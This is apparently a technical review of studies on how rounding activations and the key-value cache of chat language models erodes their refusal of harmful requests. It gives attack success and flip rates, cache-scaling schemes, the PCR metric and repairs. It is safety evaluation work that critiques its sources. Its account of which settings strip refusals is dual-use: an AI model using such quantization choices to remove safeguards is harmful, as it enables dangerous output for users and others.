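Integer codes are evenly spaced, while floating-point codes are closer together near zero. This is because some of their bits store an exponent, which sets the rough size of the number, and the rest specify a value within that range. The usual 8-bit version, FP8, has one sign bit, four exponent bits and three fraction bits. Across most of its range, rounding changes a number by at most about 6%, so an outlier causes less rounding error in its neighbours than it would with integers.

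Four-bit floating point has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If the largest value in a group is 6, then 0.6 rounds to 0.5 and 5.2 rounds to 6. Eight evenly spaced magnitudes over the same range would round 0.6 to 0.86 and 5.2 to 5.14, so floating point is more accurate for small values and less accurate for large ones.

The two common 4-bit formats differ in their scales. MXFP4 uses one 8-bit scale, always a power of two, for every 32 numbers, which brings the total to 4.25 effective bits per number. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses one 8-bit floating-point scale for every 16 numbers, or about 4.5 effective bits per number, and adds one more scale for the whole tensor.

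These names describe how a number is stored but don't specify which numbers are rounded. Only the weights were rounded in Kaya's MXFP4 models, for example, so the drop in Llama 3.2 3B's compliance with jailbreaks is not evidence about the effect of 4-bit activations.

### Rounding only the activations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the only study that appears to isolate activation rounding, *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*. They kept the weights of Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits and rounded its activations with SmoothQuant or with OmniQuant, a related method that learns its scaling. They then gave the model the 520 AdvBench requests and scored its answers with the HarmBench classifier, which they had trained further on 120 hand-labelled examples.

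| Activations | Perplexity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 8.05 | 0.19% |
| 8 bits, OmniQuant | 9.85 | 33.46% |
| 8 bits, SmoothQuant | 9.56 | 41.92% |
| 4 bits, OmniQuant | 10.79 | 47.11% |
| 4 bits, SmoothQuant | 10.35 | 55.19% |

The 16-bit model complied with a single request. With 8-bit activations under SmoothQuant, it complied with 218.

These are the study's only results for quantization, but it also tested two other ways of approximating activations. Four methods for running models on encrypted data replace some of the model's functions with simpler ones, and they raised the attack success rate to between 21% and 58%. Another method, TEAL, speeds up the model by setting its smallest activations to zero. Zeroing a quarter of the activations raised perplexity only from 8.05 to 8.09, but the model complied with 28.85% of the requests. Quantizing with a coarse scale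 also turns small activations into zeros, so this result makes damage from badly scaled activations more believable.

The study's headline figure of 69.23% comes from a third experiment, which added random noise to the activations of ten chat models and reported the noise level at which each complied most. According to the paper's introduction, the noise had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B's usefulness, yet the model's perplexity rose from 8.05 to 14.79. Llama 2 7B is a better example because its attack success rate rose from 1.34% to 56.73% while its perplexity rose only from 7.84 to 7.91.

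The noise did most of its damage in the first few layers and had little effect when added only to later ones. Without approximation, harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters in Llama 2 7B's first layer. With approximation, the average cosine similarity between harmful prompts (1 means two vectors point the same way) fell from 0.52 to 0.40, and the two groups overlapped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model then mistakes harmful requests for ordinary ones. The overlap is consistent with this explanation, but a two-dimensional projection of one layer can't establish it.

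### The same method with almost no effect

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* tested SmoothQuant on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 8-bit weights as well as 8-bit activations. It also tested FP8 and LLM.int8(). These are the attack success rates on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful instructions:

| Model | 16 bits | SmoothQuant | FP8 | LLM.int8() |
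|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 10.3% | 9.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.7% | 15.3% | 12.3% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 9.3% | invalid output | 9.3% | 9.7% |

SmoothQuant made Llama comply with two more requests out of 300. On Do-Not-Answer, a separate set of 939 requests, Llama's attack success rate rose from 6.1% to 6.2%. The largest valid change in the table, for Qwen under SmoothQuant, is eight requests and could be due to chance.

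Gemma produced nonsense under SmoothQuant, and the classifiers scored this output as a 100% attack success rate. The paper excludes this result and attributes the failure to activation spikes in models with gated layers. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama and Qwen have gated layers too.

The two studies used different prompts, but this is unlikely to explain the difference between 1 point and 42 points. AdvBench was the easier test for the 16-bit model, which refused nearly all of its prompts.

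A more likely cause is that Zhang and colleagues' 8-bit setup was unusually damaging. It raised perplexity by 1.51 with only the activations rounded. Wee and colleagues used QuaRot to round both weights and activations to 4 bits in the same model, and perplexity on the same Wikipedia collection rose by a similar 1.58.

The size of the errors is also odd. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the steps about 17 times larger, so rounding errors should grow by roughly that factor. But when Zhang and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the errors at one point in the network, its standard deviation grew only from 0.027 to 0.035 under SmoothQuant. This suggests that most of the error came from something other than ordinary rounding, such as clipping caused by a scale that was too small. If so, the 42% reflects badly set scales and is not a result to expect from every W8A8 model.

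*Preserving Fairness and Safety* concludes that dynamic methods are more stable than static ones. However, the comparison does not separate the type of method from its precision, because both dynamic methods use 8 bits while two of the three static methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use 4. SmoothQuant, the 8-bit static method, did almost as well as the dynamic ones on Llama and Qwen, as the paper acknowledges, so precision seems to matter more. On Arabic prompts, rounding Llama's activations to 8 bits did less harm than rounding its weights to 4. Its share of safe answers fell from 31.9% to 30.4% in FP8 and 26.5% under SmoothQuant, but to 24.7% under AWQ and 15.3% under GPTQ.

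A developer's own tests also found little change. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the language model Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 89.7% in FP8 and 88.5% in NVFP4. It answered 81.5%, 81.6% and 82.1% of harmless requests, respectively. These totals could hide changes on individual prompts that cancel out. The NVFP4 result is also weak evidence about 4-bit activations, because a model labelled NVFP4 may still compute with activations at higher precision.

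### Activations at 4 bits

Wee and colleagues tested W4A4 versions of several models, comparing their own method with existing ones. Their main safety measure was SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions.

| W4A4 method | Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B, SafetyBench | Qwen2 7B, SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (16 bits) | 7.23 | 62.6% | 69.4% |
| Round-to-nearest | 118.39 | 37.5% | 36.5% |
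| GPTQ | 60.80 | 36.6% | 36.9% |
| QuaRot | 8.81 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| SpinQuant | 8.57 | 54.9% | 65.6% |
| OSTQuant (learned rotation and scaling) | 8.29 | 57.5% | 66.5% |

Without rotation, both models fell to about the same score from different starting points, which suggests that they were guessing. Rounding the activations probably caused most of this damage. *Calibrating Beyond English* measured an English perplexity of 8.30 for Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit GPTQ weights and 16-bit activations. The test texts differ, but not by enough to explain a perplexity of 60.80.

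With rotation, Llama still lost 5 to 8 points on SafetyBench. It's unclear what this means for refusal, since multiple-choice tests can miss even the deliberate removal of refusals. SafetyBench also measures more than safety training, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.4% on the questions about offensive content before chat training and 56.8% after. Wee and colleagues did run AdvBench on Qwen2 7B, and report that most existing methods made the model lose safety knowledge, become easier to attack, or both.

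W4A8 has even less evidence behind it. The closest test is the mixed result for QUIK in the audit of 66 variants.

If rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits barely changes the refusal rate, then rounding the activations probably has little effect, unless the two effects cancel out. At 4 bits, safety scores fell when both were rounded, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from the activations. Separating the two effects would require testing four versions of one chat model (W16A16, W4A16, W16A4 and W4A4) in the same runtime, with the same rotation and the same harmful requests.

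## Rounding the key-value cache

Rounding the key-value cache saves memory in long conversations, and an operator can do it without changing the weights. Most of the evidence about its effect on refusals comes from one preprint, in which Xu and colleagues tested eleven chat models. On AdvBench, an 8-bit cache made the models answer at most 3.2% of the requests they had refused at 16 bits. A 2-bit cache made every model answer at least half of them. At 4 bits, the share ranged from 0% for Mistral-Small-24B to 90.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

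### How cache errors spread

Attention gives each earlier token a score, q·k/√d, where q is the newest token's query, k is the earlier token's cached key and d is the length of both vectors. If rounding adds an error e to the key, the score changes by q·e/√d, so errors change the score most in channels where the query is large. With vectors of 128 numbers, an error of 0.7 in a channel where the query is 10 changes the score by 0.62.

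Softmax then turns the scores into the weights for averaging the cached values. Suppose there are two earlier tokens with scores of 2 and 1, and that one channel of their values holds 3 and −1:

| | Scores | Attention weights | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 2, 1 | 73%, 27% | 3, −1 | 1.92 |
| Rounded keys | 1.4, 1.6 | 45%, 55% | 3, −1 | 0.80 |
| Rounded values | 2, 1 | 73%, 27% | 2.8, −0.9 | 1.80 |

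The output is an average of the values, so errors in the values can't change it by more than the largest error, which is 0.2 here. Errors in the keys can change the output more because they can make the model attend to a different token.

Every later token attends to the same cached entries, so a rounding error in the entries for the user's request can affect the whole answer. The error also spreads to later layers, because the next layer computes its keys and values from the altered output.

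Xu and colleagues tested whether longer text makes the damage from a 4-bit cache worse by placing 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia-style text before harmful requests. Neither Qwen-2.5-7B nor Mistral-7B got steadily worse as the text grew. They used only 100 requests at each length, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

### Which numbers share a scale

Cached keys have outlier channels, so the choice of scale matters a great deal. Suppose one key channel runs from 98 to 102 across the tokens of a text, and all the others run from −1 to 1. With 4 bits, the step sizes would be roughly as follows:

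| Scheme | Numbers that share a scale | Step in the outlier channel | Step in the other channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-tensor | the layer's whole key cache | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Per-token | all channels of one token | 6.6 to 6.9 | 6.6 to 6.9 |
| Groups of 64 | 64 neighbouring channels of one token | 6.6 to 6.9 | 6.6 to 6.9 in the outlier's group, 0.13 elsewhere |
| Per-channel | one channel across many tokens | 0.27 | 0.13 |

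Per-token scales are convenient because the runtime can compute each one as soon as the token arrives, but an outlier in one channel makes rounding coarser for every value that shares its scale. Splitting each token's values into groups of 64 limits this loss of precision to the outlier's 63 neighbours. Per-channel scales keep the outlier from affecting other channels, but the runtime has to collect several tokens before it can find a channel's range, or estimate the range in advance.

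*KIVI* (2024) uses per-channel scales for keys and per-token scales for values, a choice based on how the numbers are distributed in popular models. The method works at 2 bits without any tuning. In the reported experiments, it allowed batches up to 4 times larger and raised throughput by up to 3.47 times.

Serving software often offers FP8 instead. The documentation of SGLang, a program for serving models, describes two common versions. E4M3, the usual one, has four exponent bits and three fraction bits. E5M2 has five exponent bits and two fraction bits, which gives it a wider range but lower precision. SGLang also has experimental 4-bit floating-point caches.

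vLLM, another serving program, keeps the cache in the model's own data type under its "auto" setting. If the operator chooses FP8, there are three ways to set the scales. Without calibration, they all equal 1. The program can also estimate them from one batch of random tokens, or the operator can calibrate them on a dataset, which the documentation recommends. vLLM can also leave chosen layers of the cache unrounded. In llama.cpp, too, a rounded cache is the user's choice.

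### Flips by model and bit width

Xu and colleagues kept the weights at 16 bits and rounded only keys and values, using per-token scales with zero points in the main tests. They tested models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts from five collections. Not all of the prompts test refusal. IFEval's 541 prompts test whether a model follows formatting instructions, and 250 of XSTest's 450 are safe requests.

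The table gives the conditional flip rates on AdvBench and perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Flips, 8 bits | Flips, 4 bits | Flips, 3 bits | Flips, 2 bits | Perplexity, 16 bits | Perplexity, 4 bits | Perplexity, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 6.52 | 44,985 | 69,767 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 5.22 | 5.37 | 7.04 |
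| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.2% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% | 3.70 | 4.08 | 9.55 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% | 5.30 | 5.45 | 6.66 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% | 5.54 | 6.60 | 27.41 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | 6.86 | 7.50 | 62.12 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% | 4.59 | 4.73 | 11.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | 6.43 | 7.18 | 30.96 |
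| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 7.73 | 7.85 | 11.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | 3.71 | 4.09 | 13.47 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% | 10.02 | 10.25 | 12.02 |

The preprint calls the loss of refusals silent because perplexity doesn't reveal it, but Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity had already reached 1,803 at 6 bits. Its pass rate on IFEval, which tests ordinary instruction-following, also fell from 69.5% at 16 bits to 16.8% at 6 bits. Even a brief quality check would have caught these problems. The large losses in DeepSeek-7B and Phi-3.5-mini at 3 bits also came with large rises in perplexity.

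Mistral-7B at 4 bits is the best example of a silent change. Its perplexity rose by only 3%, but it answered 50 requests that it had refused at 16 bits, or 15.2% of its refusals. It also refused 44 that it had answered, so its refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%. Responses changed in both directions at 3 bits too. A 4-bit cache lowered the overall refusal rate on AdvBench by no more than 3.4 percentage points in ten of the eleven models, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the rate fell from 99.0% to 10.0%.

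Models flipped more often on HarmBench, where they had refused fewer requests to begin with. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B flipped 20.2% of its refusals, DeepSeek-7B 13.3% and Llama 3.1 8B 5.3%. Mixtral flipped 15.8% at 4 bits and 10.0% even at 8 bits, where its perplexity hadn't changed. Many of its 4-bit flips may therefore come from requests where a tiny error can change the answer.

Random sampling made little difference. Xu and colleagues repeated the AdvBench test on four models at a temperature of 0.6, using bit widths at which most of the models had lost refusals. The average flip rates stayed within 5 points of the original results.

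The preprint also tested Qwen-2.5-7B with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. With a 4-bit cache in the larger model, the refusal rate on 19 harmful requests fell from 63.2% to zero. The share of accepted tokens fell from 38.8% to 23.5%, and speed fell by a third. An operator might well notice these drops, although the preprint argues that the usual serving statistics gave no warning. Its argument is stronger at 3 bits, where refusals were still at zero but both statistics were close to normal or better.

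The human check of 200 answers gives only limited support for the flip rates. Xu and colleagues report that using the annotators' labels changed those rates by at most 2 points. But the recalculated rate for Llama 3.1 8B is 1.0%, which matches 5 flips among all 484 of its baseline refusals. The annotators read only 200 answers in total, so the recalculation probably kept WildGuard's labels for the rest. The small change is therefore weak evidence that the unchecked labels are accurate.

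### Keys and values

To find out which part of the cache matters more, Xu and colleagues rounded only the keys, only the values, or both. At 4 bits, the numbers of flips on AdvBench were:

| Model | Baseline refusals | Keys only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 515 | 475 | 3 | 465 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 376 | 41 | 29 | 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 328 | 38 | 29 | 50 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 478 | 23 | 9 | 26 |
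| DeepSeek-7B | 488 | 18 | 5 | 18 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 504 | 11 | 17 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 484 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 510 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 515 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The preprint attributes 76 to 102% of the damage to keys in eight of these nine models. Llama, Gemma and Mistral-Small had too few flips to support such a percentage. Qwen's result is clear, but the other eight models had a total of 138 flips from rounding keys and 91 from rounding values. At 3 bits, those totals were 521 and 130. So rounding keys usually does more harm, especially at low precision, but rounding values does harm too.

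For models such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, the preprint suggests keeping keys at 16 bits and rounding only the values. With 4-bit values, the cache would average 10 bits per number. An ordinary 8-bit cache is smaller and also preserved nearly all of these models' refusals.

Garbled text is a problem for this kind of comparison, as results for Llama 3.1 8B show. At 3 bits, rounding only the keys caused 18 flips, but rounding both keys and values caused only 8. Xu and colleagues examined 16 requests that flipped when only the keys were rounded but not when both were. With only the keys rounded, the answers to these requests averaged 1,137 characters and had a perplexity of 2.7 under the uncompressed model. With both rounded, the answers averaged 76 characters and had a perplexity of 15.2. The researchers conclude that errors in the values garbled the text and that WildGuard counted it as refusal.

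Llama's low flip rate at 3 bits probably makes its safety look better than it was. The model also refused 30.4% of the safe XSTest prompts at that setting, up from 7.6%, which suggests its judgement or its output had deteriorated.

### FP8 caches in vLLM

Most of these tests simulated rounding, by rounding each number and immediately converting it back to 16 bits. To test real serving software, Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM on 100 AdvBench requests:

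| Cache | Refusal rate | Flips | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 99% | none (baseline) | |
| FP8, E4M3 | 93% | 7 of 99 (7.1%) | 3.5% to 13.9% |
| FP8, E5M2 | 69% | 30 of 99 (30.3%) | 22.1% to 40.0% |

A simulated 8-bit integer cache flipped only 0.2% of Qwen's refusals on the full set of 520 requests. All three formats use 8 bits, so the number of bits can't explain the difference.

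FP8 can distort large keys more than a uniform 8-bit code does, because the gaps between floating-point values grow with the size of the number. With a scale of 1, the only values E5M2 can store from 64 up to but not including 128 are 64, 80, 96 and 112. Every value in the earlier example's outlier channel, from 98 to 102, would become 96. E4M3 has steps of 8 in this range and would store either 96 or 104. A uniform 8-bit code covering −1 to 102 has steps of only 0.4.

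This would fit the poor results for Qwen, whose first layer has large outliers. Clipping is a less likely explanation, because E5M2 has the wider range and still did worse.

Other parts of vLLM may have contributed. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues explain in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* that vLLM's FP8 setting stores the cache in E4M3 and runs the entire attention computation in it too. Rounding the queries or attention weights could also change refusals. Xu and colleagues don't say whether attention ran in E4M3 on their RTX 3090, an older graphics card, or how they set the scales.

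A smaller test on AMD hardware avoids some of this uncertainty. The researchers stored Qwen's cache in real low-bit formats, then converted it back to 16 bits for attention. Of 19 harmful requests that the model had refused, one flipped with 8-bit integers, three with E4M3 and all 19 with 4-bit integers. The difference between the two 8-bit formats is too small to rank them, but the failure at 4 bits confirms that the main result for Qwen is not an artefact of simulation.

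The vLLM test covered only Qwen-2.5-7B, so the 30.3% is cause for concern about that model but can't be used as an estimate for FP8 caches in general.

### Per-Channel Reduction

Xu and colleagues propose a measure, Per-Channel Reduction (PCR), to predict whether finer scales will restore lost refusals. They first round one layer's cache at a time to 3 bits, with one scale for the whole layer, and find the layer that causes the most flips. They then repeat the test on that layer with a separate scale for each channel:

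PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales / flip rate with a shared scale)

The first layer of Qwen-2.5-7B was the most sensitive. On the researchers' own set of 63 prompts, a shared scale flipped 33 of 48 refusals and separate scales flipped 15, so PCR was 1 − 15/33, or 54.5%.

A second version of the measure uses rounding error instead of flips. With a step of size s, the error lies between −s/2 and s/2. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, its average square is s²/12. Let R be the range of the widest channel and R_c the range of a channel that matters for refusal. At b bits, the average squared error in that channel is then:

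Shared scale: R² / [12(2ᵇ − 1)²]

Separate scale: R_c² / [12(2ᵇ − 1)²]

Dividing the second expression by the first gives (R_c/R)², the share of the error that remains with a separate scale. Averaging over all the channels that matter for refusal gives the preprint's formula:

PCR_MSE = 1 − average(R_c²) / R²

Separate scales remove 99% of the squared error if those channels have 10% of the outlier's range (0.1² = 1% remains), but only 19% if they have 90% of its range.

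The formula assumes that steps are small compared with each channel's range, which is often false at 3 bits. A shared 3-bit scale has seven steps, so a channel with a tenth of the range covers only 0.7 of a step. If the channel's values are spread evenly and all round to a single code at the channel's centre, giving each channel its own scale removes about 98% of the squared error, close to the 99% the formula predicts. For narrower channels the reduction stays at 98%, while the formula's prediction rises towards 100%.

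The preprint gives two conflicting accounts of models with low PCR. According to its method section, the channels that matter for refusal in these models are themselves outliers, so a shared scale already suits them and separate scales bring little improvement. Its discussion also describes these channels as outliers, but says that the shared scale badly distorts them. The formula supports the method section. When R_c is close to R, the shared and separate steps are almost the same, so sharing a scale adds almost no error to the channel. The remaining error can still be large, but reducing it takes more bits.

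### Three patterns and their repairs

Xu and colleagues use PCR, together with the number of sensitive layers, to sort models into three patterns:

- Outliers swamp the channels that matter for refusal. PCR is above 70%, few layers are sensitive, and the suggested repair is one scale for each group of 64 channels.
- Outlier channels themselves carry refusal. PCR is below 30%, and the repair is to keep the sensitive layers at 16 bits.
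- Many layers each contribute some damage. Repairing one layer is not enough, so the options are to combine 16-bit layers with groups or to raise the precision of the whole cache.

Models with a PCR between 30% and 70% are intermediate cases. The lowest PCR among the eleven models in the main results was 50%, so the pattern for PCRs below 30%, in which outliers carry refusal, remains hypothetical.

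The repairs worked well on most models. In the table, the average bits include a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit zero point for each group:

| Model and cache | Repair | Flips before | Flips after | Average bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | groups of 64 | 91.8% | 2.7% | 2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, 2 bits | groups of 64 | 46.2% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | groups of 64 | 51.6% | 7.6% | 3.5 |
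| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | groups of 64 | 19.9% | 5.4% | 3.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4 bits | groups of 64 | 10.2% | 4.2% | 4.5 |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | groups of 64 | 15.2% | 7.3% | 4.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | first 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 4.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | first 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 9.1 |

The preprint gives the extra memory as 7% for Qwen and 47% for Phi, but those figures are the shares of layers kept at 16 bits. A 16-bit layer takes up four times as much space as a 4-bit one, so Qwen's cache would grow by about 21%. Phi's would more than double, making it larger than an ordinary 8-bit cache. The 8-bit cache flipped only 0.6% of Phi's refusals, so the repair makes no practical sense for Phi.

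Protecting layers helps Qwen because most of the damage starts in its first layer. Rounding that layer alone to 3 bits with a shared scale flipped 82.9% of its AdvBench refusals. When Qwen's whole cache was rounded to 4 bits, all 465 flipped answers differed from the originals at the first token. In Mistral-7B, 11 of the 32 layers each flipped more than 10% of refusals when rounded alone, and the flipped answers typically diverged at about the sixth token. Keeping Mistral's first two layers at 16 bits lowered its flip rate only from 15.2% to 10.4%, a smaller reduction than groups achieved.

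Protecting more layers doesn't always help. In a smaller test of Qwen, protecting the first two layers left 5 of 48 refusals flipped, and protecting the first four left 8. The researchers suspect that a sudden change in precision disrupts later layers, but a difference of three prompts is too small to establish this.

Groups fail on Qwen, where they left 88.2% of refusals flipped at 4 bits. PCR doesn't reliably predict this failure. Its estimates for Qwen range from 51.5% to 74.2% depending on the prompts, falling on both sides of the 70% cutoff. The highest estimate comes from AdvBench, where only two layers were highly sensitive, and in that case the preprint's decision table would recommend groups alone.

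The damage to Qwen comes mainly from errors outside the outlier channels. When the researchers rounded only the largest 5% of channels in its first layer, 16.1% of refusals flipped, compared with 75.1% when they rounded only the other 95%. Giving channels separate scales should help in that case, whereas grouping them still makes an outlier's neighbours share its scale.

The results for KIVI, which gives each key channel its own scale, support this explanation. Xu and colleagues tested a version with values in groups of 32:

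| Model | 4 bits, per-token | 4 bits, KIVI | 2 bits, per-token | 2 bits, KIVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% | 13.8% | 80.2% | 62.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 9.5% | 80.2% | 46.3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.4% | 3.3% | 83.1% | 47.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.8% | 2.4% | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7% | 1.2% | 85.3% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 0.6% | 58.1% | 17.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 2.9% |
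| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.6% | 1.2% |

KIVI never increased the flip rate. At 4 bits it prevented about 85% of Qwen's flips, even though the average squared error in the cache rose from 0.59 to 0.78. The location of the errors evidently mattered more than their average size. At 2 bits KIVI worked for Gemma and Mistral-Small but not for DeepSeek, despite its high PCR of 87.5%. According to the preprint, PCR and the number of sensitive layers don't fully explain these differences.

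Rotation, which spreads outliers across channels, also failed in one of the eight combinations of model and bit width that the researchers tried, making Qwen worse at 2 bits. They report that PCR predicted this. But Qwen's perplexity at 2 bits was already 52,878 without rotation, so this result is of little use for predicting how rotation would affect a working model.

Repairs based on PCR did generalise to one new model family. For OLMo-2 7B, which the researchers hadn't used to develop the method, PCR was 100%, and groups restored 97.2% of the lost refusals.

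### Reliability

Some of the PCR estimates depend on very few flips. Gemma's 100% comes from three flips with a shared scale and none with separate scales. On AdvBench, Gemma's most sensitive layer flipped only one refusal. The preprint reports that groups restored 75.3% of the refusals Llama 3.1 8B lost at 4 bits, a drop from four flips to one. On the researchers' own prompts, groups increased the number of Llama's flips by 45.8%.

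Several of the preprint's figures also conflict. In the main results, Mistral-Small-24B flips 1.2% of its AdvBench refusals at 3 bits, but the table on protecting layers gives a flip rate of 94.3% without protection. That table uses the smaller prompt set, yet another table shows no flips on the direct harmful requests in that set. Phi-3.5-mini's flip rate on direct harmful requests at 3 bits is 72.2% in one table and zero in another. Different settings might explain some of this, but the preprint doesn't reconcile the numbers.

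The simulation may also differ from real software. It rounds keys as soon as the model computes them, before models such as Llama rotate each key to mark its position in the text. The outliers may be different in a runtime that rounds keys after the rotation. The simulation also uses rounded keys while the model reads the prompt, whereas a runtime could use exact keys at that stage and round them only for storage. The real-format tests of Qwen suggest that these details don't change Qwen's result at 4 bits, but no such tests cover the smaller effects in Mistral or Mixtral.

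No one appears to have replicated this independently yet. Repeating the 4-bit test on Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B in an ordinary runtime would be especially useful, with an 8-bit cache and a second 16-bit run as controls.

The study's weights stayed at 16 bits, so it also doesn't show how cache rounding combines with weight rounding. A 4-bit cache changed few of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals, but the same cache might change more in a GPTQ version of the model. Rounding the weights changes the keys and values, and it could leave some refusals so marginal that a small cache error reverses them. QuaRot rounds weights, activations and cache together, but its developers measured perplexity and general ability, not refusal. A direct test would compare four versions of the same model: one without rounding, one with rounded weights, one with a rounded cache and one with both.

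## Why similar perplexity can hide different refusal rates

Zhichao Xu and colleagues argued in *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) that perplexity is a poor guide to safety in compressed models, according to Kadadekar's review of earlier work. Later results support this. With a 4-bit KV cache, Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity rose more than Mistral-7B's, but Mistral lost far more of its refusals.

Several explanations are possible. Perplexity averages over thousands of tokens, some refusals are only slightly more likely than compliance, refusal may depend on a weak internal signal, and quantization methods minimise errors on text that contains few refusals. These could all be true, but the evidence for them varies, and only some of it comes from experiments that changed a suspected cause and measured the effect.

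### Averaging

Suppose a model's mean loss, the average negative natural log-probability of each token, is 2.000 nats on a 10,000-token test text. Its perplexity is then e^2.000, or 7.389. Now suppose quantization adds 1 nat to the loss on ten tokens and changes nothing else. The probability of each of those tokens falls by a factor of 2.72, for example from 70% to 26%, but perplexity rises by only 0.1%, to e^2.001, or 7.396. If the ten tokens were the opening words of ten refusals, the model might now answer all ten requests.

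In practice, perplexity can be even less sensitive to changes in refusal. Wikipedia articles contain hardly any refusals, so a test on them may not include the affected tokens. Increases and decreases in loss can also cancel out. If the loss rises by 0.3 on half the tokens and falls by 0.3 on the rest, perplexity stays the same. The test also always supplies the true preceding text, so an error on one token doesn't affect later ones. But when a model writes its own answer, a changed token becomes part of the context for everything after it.

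This is arithmetic, so it certainly applies, but it only explains how a loss of refusals could fail to show up in perplexity. It doesn't explain why refusals change, or why Mistral-7B lost more of them than Llama did.

### Thin margins

When a runtime always picks the most probable token, a refusal can depend on a small difference in probability. Suppose a model's first token has a 52% chance of starting a refusal and a 48% chance of starting a compliant answer. The log-odds of refusal are ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08, so any shift towards compliance larger than that changes the answer. If the chance of refusal were 99%, the shift would have to exceed about 4.6.

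According to Xu and colleagues, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025) found that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, so a small error there could decide the whole answer. Of the 50 answers that flipped in Mistral-7B under a 4-bit cache, four first differed from the 16-bit version at the first token, 37 between the second and tenth, and nine later. This timing fits the explanation, but the preprint gives no figures for answers that didn't flip, and their wording may also have changed early.

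Quantization can also weaken safety after the opening of a response. In Kaya's forced-start test, where a compliant opening was already in place, 4-bit rounding still made Qwen2.5-3B more harmful.

Xu and colleagues also give a formula for thin margins. Each refused request has a margin m, the distance between the model's internal refusal score and the threshold for refusing. Quantization adds random noise to the score, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. The chance that the refusal flips is

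P(flip) = Φ(−m / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread of the margins then determines how a model fails as precision drops. In this example, both models have an average margin of 2, and the noise grows in proportion to the quantization step:

| | 4 bits (σ = 0.5) | 3 bits (σ = 1.07) | 2 bits (σ = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every margin is 2 | 0.003% flip | 3% flip | 21% flip |
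| Half are 0.5, half are 3.5 | 8% flip | 16% flip | 25% flip |

The first model seems safe at 4 bits and then fails quickly. The second loses refusals straight away but gets worse more slowly.

The formula can't explain the largest losses, however. Every refused request has a positive margin, so noise centred on 0 turns a refusal into compliance less than half the time, no matter how strong it is. But Gemma-2-9B lost 91.8% of its refusals with a 2-bit KV cache. A loss that large requires errors that push towards compliance, or damage so severe that the formula no longer describes the model.

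More noise doesn't always flip more refusals. On Xu and colleagues' own prompts, rounding the first seven layers of Mistral-7B's cache to 3 bits flipped 89.5% of refusals, while rounding all 32 layers flipped 60.5%. Errors in the later layers may have offset the earlier ones, or they may have garbled the text, which the classifier then counted as refusal.

The best support for thin refusal margins comes from an experiment in which Xu and colleagues probably widened them by adding a system prompt with instructions to refuse requests involving illegal activity, violence or harmful content. The published percentages imply that the prompt raised the number of AdvBench requests Mistral-7B refused at 16 bits from 328 to 512, and reduced the number that flipped with a 4-bit cache from 50 to three. DeepSeek-7B's flip rate at 3 bits fell from 51.6% to 11.1%.

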